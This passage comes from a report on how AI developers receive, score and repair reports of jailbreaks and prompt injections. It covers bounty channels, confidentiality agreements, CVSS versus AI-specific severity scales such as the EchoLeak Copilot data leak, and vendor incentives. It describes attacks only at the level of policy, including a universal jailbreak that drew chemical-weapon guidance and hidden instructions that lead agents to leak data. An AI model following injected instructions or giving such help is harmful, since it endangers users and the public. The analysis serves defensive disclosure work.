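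Someone who finds a flaw shared by several models has to report it to each developer separately, because recipients do not normally pass reports on. Longpre and colleagues suggest that competition discourages developers from doing so. If the finder gives up after one form, the first developer may repair its model while the others remain exposed and unaware of the flaw.

A similar problem arises when one company builds a product on another's model, because someone who finds a flaw may not know whose model it is. Piao and colleagues recommend that the company that built the product either forward reports to the model's developer or name the developer and direct researchers to its policy.

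Longpre and colleagues built a tool, FLARE-AI, to reduce this work. It begins with three yes-or-no questions: whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone with bad intent could use it, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. If it involves such material, the tool directs the finder to specialist authorities and blocks the normal submission. Otherwise, the answers determine which questions come next. Only six fields are required, but a finder can fill in up to 30.

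The finder can then download the report or send it to several developers, agencies and databases at once. The tool suggests recipients based on the affected model and produces a file their systems can read automatically.

Nobody appears to have measured whether FLARE-AI leads to more reports or faster triage. In trial sessions, security researchers used early versions of the form to report flaws they had already found, and the team corrected the unclear terms and missing options they pointed out. Those sessions tested whether people could use the form, and Longpre and colleagues leave its wider effects to future work.

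The tool should save finders time, but it cannot make a vendor accept a report. Easier submission might also slow triage. Some of the researchers consulted warned that reports differing only by small changes to the prompt could flood the system, and suggested detecting duplicates by similar meaning instead of exact wording.

### Where a jailbreak report can go

Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) argue in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* that researchers often have no safe and reliable way to report jailbreaks. They object to missing reporting channels, restrictive confidentiality agreements, and developers grading the severity of jailbreaks in their own models. Rich Barton-Cooper is a research manager at MATS, which trains AI safety researchers, and Adam Gleave runs FAR.AI, a nonprofit that tests models for developers before release.

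The table shows the routes that the companies, and Barton-Cooper and Gleave, described between May and August 2026. It also includes a general OpenAI form from the FLARE-AI survey.

| Company and type of jailbreak | Route | Open to | Terms or response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: help with cyberattacks from Claude Fable 5 | Form on HackerOne, a bounty platform | Anyone | No confidentiality agreement, no payment; finder and company agree when to publish |
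| Anthropic: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Private bounty | Accepted applicants | Confidentiality agreement that still applies after a fix |
| Anthropic: other jailbreaks | Email address | Anyone | Unclear whether the promise of a reply in three business days applies |
| OpenAI: biological risks | Private bounty | Accepted applicants | Confidentiality agreement |
| OpenAI: other jailbreaks | General form for reporting content | Anyone | Designed for ordinary users and developers |
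| Google | Feedback buttons and a legal-complaint form in the product | Users | No guarantee of action |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | Email address | Anyone | Automated reply in one known case |

According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, Meta also excludes jailbreaks from its disclosure program. They mention no other route there.

In the known case at SpaceXAI, Barton-Cooper himself emailed the company in October 2025 about a universal jailbreak. He included redacted evidence that the model had given step-by-step guidance on building a chemical weapon. He received only an automated response. The company may have fixed the flaw without telling him, but he had no way to find out. One case cannot show how SpaceXAI treats reports in general, though this one was about as serious as a jailbreak report can be.

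Anthropic's public policy excludes jailbreaks from rewards, but the company gives an email address for reporting them and asks for enough detail to reproduce the problem. Barton-Cooper and Gleave therefore slightly overstate the case when they write that a researcher outside the private bounties has nowhere to take a weapons-related jailbreak safely. The policy lacks a clear statement of what happens after a researcher sends a report.

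Someone who reports a jailbreak by email may also lack legal protection. Many disclosure policies include a "safe harbor", a promise not to sue researchers who follow the rules. Piao and colleagues found safe harbors in 67% of policies that mention AI and 18% of those that don't. But testing a model for dangerous answers usually breaks the developer's terms of use, and a safe harbor may not cover types of flaws the policy excludes.

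One of Barton-Cooper and Gleave's complaints is about bounties that open for only a month or two. OpenAI has dealt with this, at least for biology. In July OpenAI (2026) announced that its biology bounty would become an ongoing program with rolling applications, covering GPT-5.6 and later frontier models. Applicants must still pass a selection process and sign a confidentiality agreement.

### Google's reasons for excluding jailbreaks

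When Google launched a dedicated bounty for its AI products, SecurityWeek reported, it said that a reward program was not the right format for problems with a model's content. Google still wants to hear about these problems, but it directs researchers to the reporting functions in its products, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Launches AI Bug Bounty with $30,000 Top Reward*.

Both articles say prompt injections are also out of scope. This exclusion is probably narrower than it sounds, since Longpre and colleagues found that Google's program accepts three of the four kinds of prompt attack Google defines.

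Google's policies also state that a jailbreak affects only the user's own session. This is a good reason to exclude most jailbreaks, because someone who tricks a chatbot into being rude has hardly harmed anyone else. Google's older *Abuse Vulnerability Reward Program Rules* excluded harmful answers that were already available online. But neither reason covers a universal jailbreak that produces new and useful help with a weapon, because the potential victims are outside the conversation.

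Google also argues that it may be impossible to prevent jailbreaks completely, and that dealing with them takes long-term work across several disciplines. Barton-Cooper and Gleave dispute the second point, saying that some methods let a developer block a whole class of jailbreaks after seeing a few examples. Even if Google is right on both points, they are mainly reasons not to promise a complete repair or pay for every variant. Google could still use a report to block a particular technique while it looks for a better defense.

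The in-product functions are poorly suited to reporting jailbreaks. Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried them and found that a user can mark an answer as unsafe but gets no acknowledgment, cannot track the report, and has nowhere to explain how they got the answer. Google might therefore learn about one bad response without learning how to reproduce the jailbreak on other topics.

### Confidentiality agreements

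OpenAI and Anthropic require participants in their private bounties to sign a non-disclosure agreement. The agreement for OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* covered all prompts, answers, findings and communications. Anthropic's agreement, as Barton-Cooper and Gleave quote it, forbids participants from disclosing jailbreaks, "even resolved ones", outside the program without express consent.

There is a serious case for secrecy. A successful submission to a weapons-related bounty may contain both a working method and the dangerous answers it produced. Publishing either before a repair could help an attacker, as Barton-Cooper and Gleave accept.

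Secrecy is harder to justify after a repair, but it can still be useful because a jailbreak that one developer has blocked may work on another company's model, or on the original model with different wording. Anthropic's draft severity scale for cyber jailbreaks accounts for this kind of exposure by giving a technique a lower discoverability score if a trusted reporter keeps it confidential than if it is public.

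These arguments support keeping the prompts and answers secret, but they are much weaker reasons to hide that a jailbreak existed, how serious it was, or how long the developer took to fix it. Under the current terms, researchers in the private bounties cannot freely publish the dates outsiders need to calculate repair times.

The agreements may also slow repair at other companies. Barton-Cooper and Gleave say it is unclear whether a participant may warn a second developer whose model has the same weakness. In its public bounty policy, Anthropic says it will never try to restrict anyone from reporting similar flaws to other organizations, but the wording of the agreement makes it doubtful that this applies to jailbreaks submitted through the private program.

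Some researchers respond by staying out of the bounties or publishing their jailbreaks on social media. Barton-Cooper and Gleave quote a forum user with relevant expertise who thought an NDA was "a lot to ask". Such comments show that the terms put some people off, but not how many useful reports the companies lose.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose a narrower agreement. It would keep full prompts and harmful answers confidential but let researchers describe their work in general terms once the flaw is fixed or an agreed period has passed. It would also let researchers inform governments and other affected developers. Eventually, Barton-Cooper and Gleave want an independent organization to receive jailbreak reports, alert every affected company and publish figures on repair times. They see FLARE-AI, which can route reports to CERT/CC, as an early step toward such an organization.

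### The case of an open channel

A private program also limits how many reports a company has to check. In October 2026, SecurityWeek (2026) reported that Google had temporarily stopped accepting product vulnerability reports through its open-source bounty. Garland (2026), in *Google's Open-Source Bug Bounty Program Has A Big AI Problem*, linked the freeze to the many poorly researched reports written with AI. That bounty covers ordinary software, but an open channel for jailbreak reports could have the same problem, because reports that differ only in wording are easy to produce and it takes a specialist to check whether a model has given real help with a pathogen.

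Companies can reduce the work of reviewing reports while still accepting them. Anthropic's public bounty requires a working demonstration and lets staff close theoretical or false reports written by AI.

Anthropic has opened a HackerOne program, announced along with its draft severity scale, for researchers to report cyber jailbreaks in Claude Fable 5. According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, anyone can submit a report without an NDA, publish after agreeing on the timing with Anthropic, and report the same jailbreak to other vendors.

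They attribute this openness to outside pressure. The US government had reportedly suspended access to Fable 5 within days of its launch because of an alleged cyber jailbreak, so Anthropic had a strong reason to show it could handle reports. The timing fits this explanation, but the subject matter may also have played a part. Security professionals have decades of experience with coordinated disclosure, and many of the skills that Fable 5's safeguards restrict are also useful to defenders. Instructions for a chemical weapon have far fewer legitimate uses, so leaking them would do more harm and less good.

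That difference justifies stricter handling of the dangerous material in a weapons-related report, but it doesn't explain why only selected applicants should have a dedicated channel for submitting one. Anthropic could accept such reports from anyone and still require the finder to keep the prompts and answers secret.

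## How severity is scored, and who does the scoring

Once a vendor accepts a report, it has to decide how soon to work on it, usually starting from a severity score. The standard scoring system for software is the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), maintained by FIRST, an international association of security response teams. Scores run from 0 to 10 and are grouped into low (0.1 to 3.9), medium (4.0 to 6.9), high (7.0 to 8.9) and critical (9.0 to 10).

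A flaw's severity band often matters more than its exact score. A company might interrupt other work for a critical flaw and leave a medium one for the next scheduled release. A flaw scored 8.9, which is rated high, could therefore wait much longer than one scored 9.0, which is rated critical. *Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies* (Wunder, Kurtz and colleagues, 2023) reports a survey of 196 CVSS users, 59% of whom said they used the system to decide what to deal with first.

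How much the scores affect repair times is less clear. Maintainers of the packages that AI models use fixed critical flaws faster than other flaws, but a 2026 study of the Linux kernel concluded that CVE severity doesn't matter.

Scores can also come too late to help. *On Predicting Vulnerability Severity Using In-Context Learning* (2026) cites research that found about half of real-world exploits occurred before anyone had published a CVSS score.

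### How CVSS works

The main part of CVSS is the base score, which FIRST says represents the qualities of a flaw that stay the same over time and for all users. In version 3.1, the scorer chooses a value for each of eight inputs.

| Input | What the scorer decides | Possible values |
|---|---|---|
| Attack vector | How close the attacker must get | Network, adjacent network, local, physical |
| Attack complexity | Whether success depends on conditions outside the attacker's control | Low, high |
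| Privileges required | What access the attacker needs beforehand | None, low, high |
| User interaction | Whether another person must do something, such as open a file | None, required |
| Scope | Whether the damage extends beyond the flawed component's security authority | Unchanged, changed |
| Confidentiality | How much information the attacker can obtain | None, low, high |
| Integrity | How much the attacker can alter | None, low, high |
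| Availability | How much the attacker can disrupt | None, low, high |

Each value has a fixed weight, except that the weight for privileges also depends on scope. A calculator combines the weights using the formulas in *CVSS v3.1 Equations*, from the National Vulnerability Database (NVD), the US government's catalogue of software flaws.

- **Exploitability** = 8.22 × attack vector × attack complexity × privileges required × user interaction.
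- **Combined loss** = 1 − (1 − confidentiality) × (1 − integrity) × (1 − availability).
- **Impact** = 6.42 × combined loss if the scope is unchanged. If it has changed, impact = 7.52 × (combined loss − 0.029) − 3.25 × (combined loss − 0.02)¹⁵.
- **Base score** = exploitability + impact, multiplied by 1.08 if the scope has changed. The calculator caps the result at 10 and rounds it up to one decimal place. If the impact is zero, so is the score.

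The base score leaves out things a vendor would want to know, including how many people use the product, whether anyone is attacking it and how hard the repair will be. Two optional scores cover some of this. One accounts for changes over time, such as the appearance of a working exploit, and the other for a particular user's systems. Of the people surveyed, 70% wanted to adjust the base score with at least one of these optional scores, but only 55% used them at work.

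FIRST warns against relying on the base score alone. Its guide to the newer version 4.0, reproduced in CISO2CISO's *CVSS v4.0 User Guide* (2023), explains that the score measures severity, not risk.

### EchoLeak's two scores

Microsoft scored EchoLeak, the Copilot email flaw, at 9.3 and the NVD scored it at 7.5, both using CVSS version 3.1. GCVE's copy of the record includes both sets of inputs, so readers can check each score.

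The scorers agreed that an attack could be made over the network, had low complexity, and required no privileges or action by the victim. Both scores therefore have an exploitability of 8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.85, or 3.887. The scorers also agreed that the loss of confidentiality was high and that availability was unaffected, but they disagreed about the other two inputs, scope and integrity.

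| | Microsoft | NVD |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Changed | Unchanged |
| Integrity | Low (0.22) | None (0) |
| Confidentiality | High (0.56) | High (0.56) |
| Combined loss | 0.657 | 0.560 |
| Impact | 4.717 | 3.595 |
| Exploitability + impact | 8.604 | 7.482 |
| After the 1.08 multiplier | 9.29 | Does not apply |
| Base score | 9.3 (critical) | 7.5 (high) |

Both scores are arithmetically correct. Changing only the NVD's answer on scope would have raised its score to 8.6, and changing only its answer on integrity would have raised it to 8.2. Both results are still in the "high" band, so EchoLeak's critical rating depended on both of Microsoft's judgments.

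Scope can reasonably be argued either way. The user had allowed Copilot to read the data, which suggests the leak stayed within Copilot's authority, but the data belonged to other services, such as Outlook, which suggests it did not. Version 4.0 drops the scope question. According to Sophos' *Prioritizing patching*, scorers instead rate the damage to the vulnerable system and to any subsequent systems separately. That should make such disagreements easier to see, though scorers still have to decide where one system ends.

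Neither score explains why the repair took five months. Both appeared in June 2025, after Microsoft had finished the work, and Microsoft may have used a different rating when it first assigned the flaw to a team.

### Whether scorers agree

Scope is a common source of disagreement. Wunder and colleagues gave each of 196 participants four flaws in ordinary software to score. One participant wrote that asking ten people about scope would get "10 coin tosses". For each of the five flaws whose scope ratings they examined, about 60% of participants chose "unchanged" and 40% chose "changed".

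Participants also disagreed about what counts as user interaction. On some websites, an attacker can store code that runs in the browser of anyone who visits the page. In FIRST's examples, the visit counts as user interaction, but only 58% of participants counted it.

Nine months later, 59 of the participants scored two of the same flaws again, and 68% of them gave at least one flaw a score in a different severity band. Of the 118 repeated ratings, 51 (43%) changed band, 27 upward and 24 downward. Participants were therefore inconsistent, but they did not become generally stricter or more lenient.

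Years of experience with CVSS made no measurable difference to accuracy. People who consulted the official documents while scoring were more accurate, but about 30% of participants had never read them.

These results probably overstate the disagreement in everyday work. Wunder and colleagues deliberately chose inputs and flaws that experts found difficult. Participants also worked alone, but 55% said colleagues always or often reviewed their scores at work.

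Published scores also differ. *The Cathedral and the Bazaar of Software Vulnerabilities* (Zhang, Massacci and Zhang, 2026) compared the NVD's ratings with those of the organizations that issue CVE records, many of which are vendors. The scores differed for 26,931 of the 43,997 flaws rated by both, or 61%.

Some of the differences have good explanations. A vendor may know that its product has a protection on by default, while the NVD may have only a one-sentence description. Zhang and colleagues consulted the NVD, six of the issuing organizations and seven other experts. They grouped the causes into eight types, including human error, missing information, different assumptions about risk and ambiguity in CVSS.

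Agreement with the NVD appears to have improved recently. Before February 2025, 48% of the organizations differed from the NVD on at least one input in their typical record, compared with 16% afterwards. But flaws that the NVD never scored are counted as agreements, so some of the improvement could be due to the NVD scoring fewer flaws.

Vendors could use language models to score reports faster, but the published results so far are discouraging. In *Narratives Mislead*, Feng, Li and Zhang (2026) tested eight models on 240 bounty reports about ordinary software. With prompting alone, the best model chose the correct severity band for 49.6% of reports, while answering "medium" every time would have been right for 39.2%.

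Most of the models' errors were overestimates of severity. When the models received an example report first, none correctly rated more than one of the 25 low-severity flaws. Feng and colleagues attribute this partly to the reports, which often describe what a flaw could lead to instead of what the finder has demonstrated.

The test included GPT-4o and Llama 3.1, which are well behind current models. A newer model might do much better, but the benchmark uses the score that the vendor and finder agreed on as the right answer. Experienced people often change their own ratings, so even a very good scorer would probably disagree with some of those answers.

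There does not appear to be a comparable study of whether people agree on the severity of jailbreaks or prompt injections.

### Likelihood and decision trees

The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) estimates the chance that attackers will exploit a flaw in the next 30 days. GCVE lists an estimate of 7.17% for EchoLeak on 16 November 2026, higher than about 94% of the flaws in the system. STAR Labs' *Microsoft 365 Copilot's Business Chat* (2025) covers another data leak in Copilot. That leak has a CVSS score of 7.5, the same as the NVD's score for EchoLeak, but an EPSS estimate of only 0.69%. A company that ranked the two flaws by EPSS would put EchoLeak well ahead.

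EPSS mainly helps organizations decide which published flaws to patch first. It needs a CVE record, so it cannot help a vendor with a new private report or a jailbreak that never gets a record. Its estimate for EchoLeak is also hard to interpret, because Microsoft repaired the service before publishing the record.

Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC) replaces a numerical score with a decision tree, a series of questions whose answers lead to an action. In the version for software suppliers, the actions are to defer the repair, schedule it, release it outside the normal cycle or work on it immediately.

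CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, publishes some of the answers for its own version of the tree. For EchoLeak, it recorded that there was no known exploitation, that an attack could be automated, and that the technical impact was "total". An organization using the tree would still have to consider how important Copilot is to its work and whether a failure could harm the public.

A decision tree makes it easier to see why one flaw is prioritized over another, but it doesn't remove the need for judgment. According to the record's change log, CISA first rated EchoLeak's technical impact as "partial", then changed it to "total" three days later.

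### Why model flaws fit badly

CVSS has no input for how often an attack succeeds. The closest input is attack complexity, which covers conditions outside the attacker's control. If a scorer counted a model's randomness as one of those conditions and kept the NVD's other values, EchoLeak's score would fall from 7.5 (high) to 5.9 (medium). If the scorer ignored randomness, an attack that worked once in 20 attempts could get the same score as one that worked every time.

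A scale can include reliability as a separate criterion. *Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025) has experts rate model flaws from 1 to 10 on severity, breadth, novelty and reproducibility. Reproducibility covers how consistently a flaw recurs across repeated attempts and changes in the prompt's wording. A vendor could use that score to distinguish a fluke from a dependable attack without rejecting either report.

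The harm from a prompt injection also depends on what the model can do. Hidden text on a web page might make a simple chatbot give a silly summary, but it could make an agent with access to the user's bank account send money. Joseph Thacker, a security researcher, argues in *Prompt Injection Isn't a Vulnerability* that in about 95% of cases the real flaw is what the application allows the model to do after it reads the injected instructions.

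Because a base score is meant to be the same for all users, a model's developer cannot accurately score a weakness that thousands of companies inherit in different products. Thacker's argument also matters for triage, where some vendors close reports as duplicates because each mentions prompt injection, even though the flaws have different effects and need different repairs.

*SkillVetBench* (2026) provides some evidence that CVSS can miss risks in AI agents. It compared CVSS 4.0 scores with agent-specific ratings for "skills", add-ons that give an agent new abilities. Mean CVSS scores were low, at 1.84 for skills that exposed data and 2.30 for those with supply-chain risks, yet these skills were rated suspicious in the agent-specific assessment. Part of the danger came from instructions and outside components that took effect only when the agent ran.

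A language model made that assessment, so we cannot tell from the comparison which rating was right. EchoLeak also exposed data and received a high or critical CVSS score, which suggests that CVSS scores can reflect the severity of some serious leaks in AI products.

Jailbreaks fit CVSS worst of all. If a jailbroken chatbot explains how to make a dangerous pathogen, the attacker has not stolen confidential data, altered anything or interrupted the service. On a strict reading, all three impact inputs are "none" and the score is zero. The actual severity depends on how much more the answer helps someone cause harm than a textbook, a search engine or another model would.

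### Scales made for AI

Microsoft assigns its own severity labels, which do not always match CVSS bands. It labeled the second Copilot flaw "critical", although the flaw's CVSS score was in the "high" band. Microsoft's classification for AI systems rates a prompt injection mainly by its security consequences, such as whether an attacker can obtain another user's data.

Anthropic's draft Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale covers jailbreaks that help with cyberattacks. According to Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?*, the company proposed an industry framework on 30 June 2026, when it announced the return of Claude Fable 5 after a brief government-imposed suspension. It published the draft in July. The levels run from CJS-0, "informational", to CJS-4, "critical", and Anthropic intends each to be several times more serious than the one below.

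A grader scores the jailbreak on four axes:

- **Capability gain:** how far the jailbreak takes attackers beyond the tools they already have. Output that speeds up experts scores higher than output that only helps novices.
- **Breadth:** how many kinds of attack or target the technique works for. A technique that works for only a single vulnerability scores zero.
- **Ease of weaponization:** how little work and skill it takes to turn a known technique into an attack.
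- **Discoverability:** how easily an attacker could obtain the technique. A public one gets the maximum score.

The sum of the four scores determines a provisional level. If capability gain is zero, the grader assigns CJS-0. Otherwise, the grader can raise the provisional level but not lower it. Reasons for raising it include an exceptionally dangerous output, a combination with other open flaws, and no prospect of a repair soon.

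Anthropic illustrates capability gain with Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used logging software. The flaw became public in December 2021, and a jailbreak that made a model find it then would have given attackers something no other tool could provide. Today every security scanner detects Log4Shell, so the same jailbreak would score zero for capability gain and receive CJS-0.

A jailbreak's CJS level accounts for information that is available elsewhere, so it can become outdated. The jailbreak may become less serious as public tools improve, or more serious if someone posts it online. The discoverability axis also scores confidential techniques lower than public ones. If Anthropic ranked repairs strictly by CJS level, a researcher who published a jailbreak might get a faster repair than one who reported it privately.

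The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group whose members include Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, proposed its own framework for grading jailbreaks in November 2026. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (Ferreira, 2026) compares it to CVSS and lists three factors: capability gain, scope and ease of deployment. These closely resemble the first three of Anthropic's axes. If the Forum does not also consider discoverability, a secret technique and a public one could receive the same grade.

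The choice of scale can determine which flaw a vendor fixes first. Suppose a company has three open reports:

- **Data theft:** hidden instructions can make its office assistant leak a user's files without a click. There are no known attacks.
- **Jailbreak:** a technique posted online gets its model to give expert help with many kinds of cyberattack.
- **Exploited bug:** criminals are already using a medium-severity bug in its coding agent.

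| Scale | Likely first | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| CVSS base score | Data theft | Large loss of confidentiality, with no action by the victim |
| EPSS | Exploited bug | Attacks are already under way |
| SSVC | Exploited bug | Active exploitation usually leads to a more urgent action |
| Microsoft's labels | Data theft | An attacker can take another user's data |
| CJS | Jailbreak | High on all four axes |
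| Frontier Model Forum proposal | Jailbreak | Large capability gain, broad and easy to use |

None of these rankings is unreasonable, but the company has one group of engineers for all three reports and no common scale for comparing them. There is no agreed way to decide whether a CJS-3 jailbreak should be fixed before a data leak with a CVSS score of 8.

### Whether vendors grade their own flaws low

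Barton-Cooper and Gleave argue that developers have an incentive to understate the severity of jailbreaks. Companies like to advertise that their models withstood outside testing, and admitting that someone found a universal jailbreak would undermine that claim. The two also report that developers listen to findings from Gleave's organization, FAR.AI, but dispute their severity.

The incentive is real, but Barton-Cooper and Gleave do not compare developers' grades with independent ones. A dispute over severity doesn't show which side is right. Developers rarely publish their grades for individual jailbreaks, so outsiders cannot check them for a pattern.

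Ordinary software allows a rough test, because both vendors and the NVD publish scores. When the two disagree, a typical vendor scores flaws about 0.3 points lower than the NVD, according to a regression by Zhang and colleagues, before small adjustments for factors such as the length of the description. The regression starts at 1.48 points below the NVD and adds 1.2 points for vendors. Zhang and colleagues conclude that vendors tend to score flaws 1.2 points higher than the NVD, but that figure leaves out the starting value.

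This is little evidence that vendors systematically undergrade flaws. But the NVD is not a fully independent check, since it is more likely to agree with a vendor's score when the vendor publishes first. The comparison also leaves out flaws that vendors refused to accept, where undergrading would do the most damage. A vendor can score a flaw higher than the NVD does, as Microsoft did with EchoLeak.

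Vendors can reply that they know their systems best. One organization that issues CVE records told Zhang and colleagues that its own scores might be more reliable than the NVD's, because the NVD handles too many flaws to test each one thoroughly. Finders also have an interest in the score. Bounties usually rise with severity, so a finder has reason to emphasize the worst possible outcome.

Both arguments have some merit for jailbreaks. A developer can see whether its other safeguards would have caught an attacker, while a finder may see only the model's answer. But a finder who lacks this information will struggle to challenge the developer's grade.

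Anthropic's draft addresses part of the complaint by publishing its criteria, and Barton-Cooper and Gleave support it. The rule against lowering a provisional level gives some protection, but only after the four axes have scores. A company that wanted a lower grade could still give a low score for capability gain, which requires judging what attackers can already do.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose letting finders appeal to an independent expert. The company's leadership would have to approve any decision to overrule the expert, and the company would publish how often that happened.

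Checking a sample of grades would take less work. The National Vulnerability Database (NVD) already does this with organizations that score software flaws. *CVSS v3.1 Statistics for VulDB* (2025) compares 320 input values from 40 records by VulDB, another vulnerability database, with the NVD's own values and finds that 65.9% match. It also gives reasons for individual disagreements. An auditor of jailbreak grades would need access to dangerous prompts and answers, but could publish the match rate without revealing them.

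Developers could also publish the four axis scores with the final CJS level. Outsiders could then see which judgment produced that level, much as they can with EchoLeak, without learning how to carry out the attack.

### Scores and repair times

Neither CVSS nor Anthropic's draft sets a repair deadline for each severity level, and Microsoft's labels carry no public deadline either. The three factors in the Frontier Model Forum's proposal describe the jailbreak, not the developer's response. A vendor can set its own deadline for each level, but outsiders can hold it to that deadline only if it publishes both the deadline and the severity level it assigned.

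SSVC comes closer because its outcomes are about timing, but "immediate" doesn't specify a date. CISA sets dates in its list of flaws that attackers are known to have exploited. According to GCVE, CISA added a flaw in Quest's device-management software on 20 April 2026, with action due by 4 May. Evidence of an attack triggered that two-week deadline, regardless of the flaw's severity score. The deadline also applied to organizations using the software, which had to apply the vendor's mitigations or stop using the product.

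Under Anthropic's draft, a grader may raise a jailbreak's CJS level because no repair is likely soon. If higher levels had shorter repair deadlines, some of the jailbreaks that are hardest to repair would get the least time. Separate deadlines could avoid this, with a short one for a mitigation, such as blocking the known technique, and a longer one for the root-cause fix.

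## Who bears the cost of an unfixed flaw

A severity score estimates how much harm a flaw could do, but most of that harm usually falls on people outside the company that has to fix it. The vendor pays for engineers, testing and delayed releases, while its users lose data or money if an attacker exploits the flaw before it is fixed.

### Why a vendor waits too long

Arora, Telang and Xu (2008), in *Optimal Policy for Software Vulnerability Disclosure*, modeled how a vendor of ordinary software decides when to release a patch. They argue that a vendor bearing only part of its users' losses will normally fix a flaw later than would be best for everyone.

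This illustration is much simpler than their model and uses invented numbers. Suppose that fixing a flaw in *t* days costs the vendor *K/t* dollars. A quick repair costs more because the vendor has to pull people off other projects and rush the testing. Each day the flaw stays open, users lose an average of *a* dollars, and the vendor bears a share *s* of that loss through refunds, lost customers or damages.

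- **Cost to the vendor:** K/t + s × a × t
- **Cost to everyone:** K/t + a × t

Waiting one more day saves the vendor about K/t² in repair costs and adds s × a to the losses it bears. The vendor's total cost is lowest when these amounts are equal, at t = √(K/(s × a)). The repair time that minimizes the total cost to everyone is √(K/a), because that total includes all the losses and not only the vendor's share.

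With K = 9,000,000 and a = 10,000, the best repair time for everyone is 30 days, but a vendor that bears one-ninth of the losses takes 90 days.

| Vendor's share of losses | Days to fix | Cost of repair | Total losses from the flaw | Cost to everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/9 | 90 | $100,000 | $900,000 | $1,000,000 |
| 1/4 | 60 | $150,000 | $600,000 | $750,000 |
| 4/9 | 45 | $200,000 | $450,000 | $650,000 |
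| 1 | 30 | $300,000 | $300,000 | $600,000 |

The vendor with a one-ninth share saves about $133,000 by taking 90 days instead of 30 to fix the flaw, but this costs everyone else about $533,000. A vendor that correctly counts only its own costs would choose the slower fix even if it were neither careless nor malicious.

Repair time is inversely proportional to the square root of the vendor's share of the loss, so halving the time takes a share four times as large. Most of the benefit therefore comes well before the vendor bears the whole loss. Publishing a flaw can also speed its repair by raising the daily losses. *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior* found that disclosure accelerates patches for ordinary software.

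In this illustration the vendor always fixes the flaw eventually, but a vendor that will soon replace the product may do better by leaving the flaw alone. With a one-ninth share, an open flaw costs the vendor about $1,111 a day, while even the cheapest repair plan costs it $200,000 in total, so the vendor saves money by never fixing the flaw if it will retire the product within 180 days. For everyone together, the repair is worth making if the product will stay in use for more than 60 days.

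That gap could matter for AI models, which developers replace often. But replacing a model ends the losses only if the new one doesn't share the weakness. Google's later Gemini models, for example, followed instructions in invisible text more readily than the earlier ones.

### What sets the share for an AI company

There appear to be no published estimates of the share for any AI company. The share probably varies a lot between kinds of flaw, because different flaws have different victims.

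Business customers who lose data through an office assistant or a coding agent can put some pressure on the vendor by complaining, refusing to renew a contract or moving to a competitor. But moving doesn't help much if the competitor's product has the same flaw. The Next Web cites an analysis of 78 studies in which every coding agent tested was vulnerable to prompt injection, including Claude Code, GitHub Copilot and Cursor.

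Competition can even lengthen the wait. An engineer who repairs an old feature isn't building a new one, and a vendor that expects a rival to release first will value that engineer's time more highly. In the illustration, this raises K, and if K quadruples, the vendor takes twice as long.

The victims of a jailbreak are usually not the developer's customers. Barton-Cooper and Gleave mention reports that the terrorist group Boko Haram trains members in jailbreaking so that they can troubleshoot weapons and plan attacks. People injured in such an attack would have no contract with the developer and no subscription to cancel. Unless a court or a government steps in, the developer may bear almost none of their losses.

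Governments can abruptly shift the consequences of an unfixed flaw onto the developer. When the US government suspended access to Claude Fable 5 over an alleged jailbreak, Anthropic lost the use of a new product, and it soon opened a public channel for reporting jailbreaks.

Reputation gives a company a reason to fix a flaw only if people hear about the flaw. Confidentiality agreements and unannounced repairs both weaken that incentive. Public grades could strengthen it, but the existing ones don't do much to help customers choose among the leading companies. According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, the nonprofit Future of Life Institute gave OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind the same C+ for risk assessment in its Summer 2026 index. Customers could still use the grades to avoid Meta, which received a D+, and SpaceXAI, which received a D−.

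### Whether liability speeds repair

Legal liability would raise the vendor's share of the losses most directly. If a court made the vendor in the illustration pay a third of them instead of a ninth, its best repair time would fall from 90 days to 52.

*A Comparative Analysis of Software Liability Policies*, a theoretical study of ordinary software, compares several legal policies for dealing with security flaws. Under loss liability, the vendor compensates users for some or all of the damage from an attack that happens before a patch exists. Under patch liability, the vendor pays users' costs of installing patches for flaws discovered before anyone exploits them. Governments can also set security standards. In the study, the best level of patch liability depends on how likely attacks are before a patch exists and how much damage they could do, so full patch liability is not always best.

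Making vendors liable for users' losses would carry over to AI products fairly easily, at least where a user can show that a particular flaw caused the loss. Making vendors liable for users' patching costs would make little difference to a hosted chatbot, because its users have nothing to install. It could matter more for coding agents that run on customers' machines.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave argue that fear of liability can also discourage companies from fixing flaws. They quote legal scholars who warned in 2024 that a developer may avoid documenting its models' risks because "creating such a record might later help plaintiffs establish negligence." If so, a company has a reason not to acknowledge a jailbreak report or assign the flaw to an engineer, since doing either would show that the company knew about it.

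The argument is more convincing for a company's internal records than for reports from outsiders. A researcher who emails a company keeps a dated copy, so ignoring the email doesn't make the evidence disappear, and a jury might well think worse of a company that never replied. But no outsider has a copy of an internal severity grade or a note from a test. If lawyers discourage staff from writing "critical" in a tracking system, the people who decide what to fix first lose the information they need.

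A company's incentive to avoid a record of a known flaw also depends on the legal rule. Such a record is dangerous to the company if a plaintiff must prove it was careless, but avoiding the record gains it much less if it must pay regardless of what it knew. If the law treated a company as knowing about a flaw once a report was delivered, the company would lose most of the advantage of not reading the report.

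Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite SB 3444, a bill to limit liability for mass harm from frontier AI, as evidence that developers care about liability. OpenAI testified in support of the bill in April 2026. Anthropic lobbied against it, and a spokesperson called it a "get-out-of-jail-free card against all liability". OpenAI retreated from its support after public criticism.

This shows that liability matters to these companies, but not that any of them ignored a report because of it. Fear of lawsuits or a large volume of email could equally explain why SpaceXAI didn't answer the email. No study appears to have compared AI repair times under different liability rules. The claims that liability speeds up repair and that it discourages record-keeping both rest mainly on reasoning about incentives, and both could be true of the same company.

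### Agents connected to GitHub Actions

It is often unclear which company should bear the loss, because the model, the tool built around it and the settings it runs under may each come from a different party.

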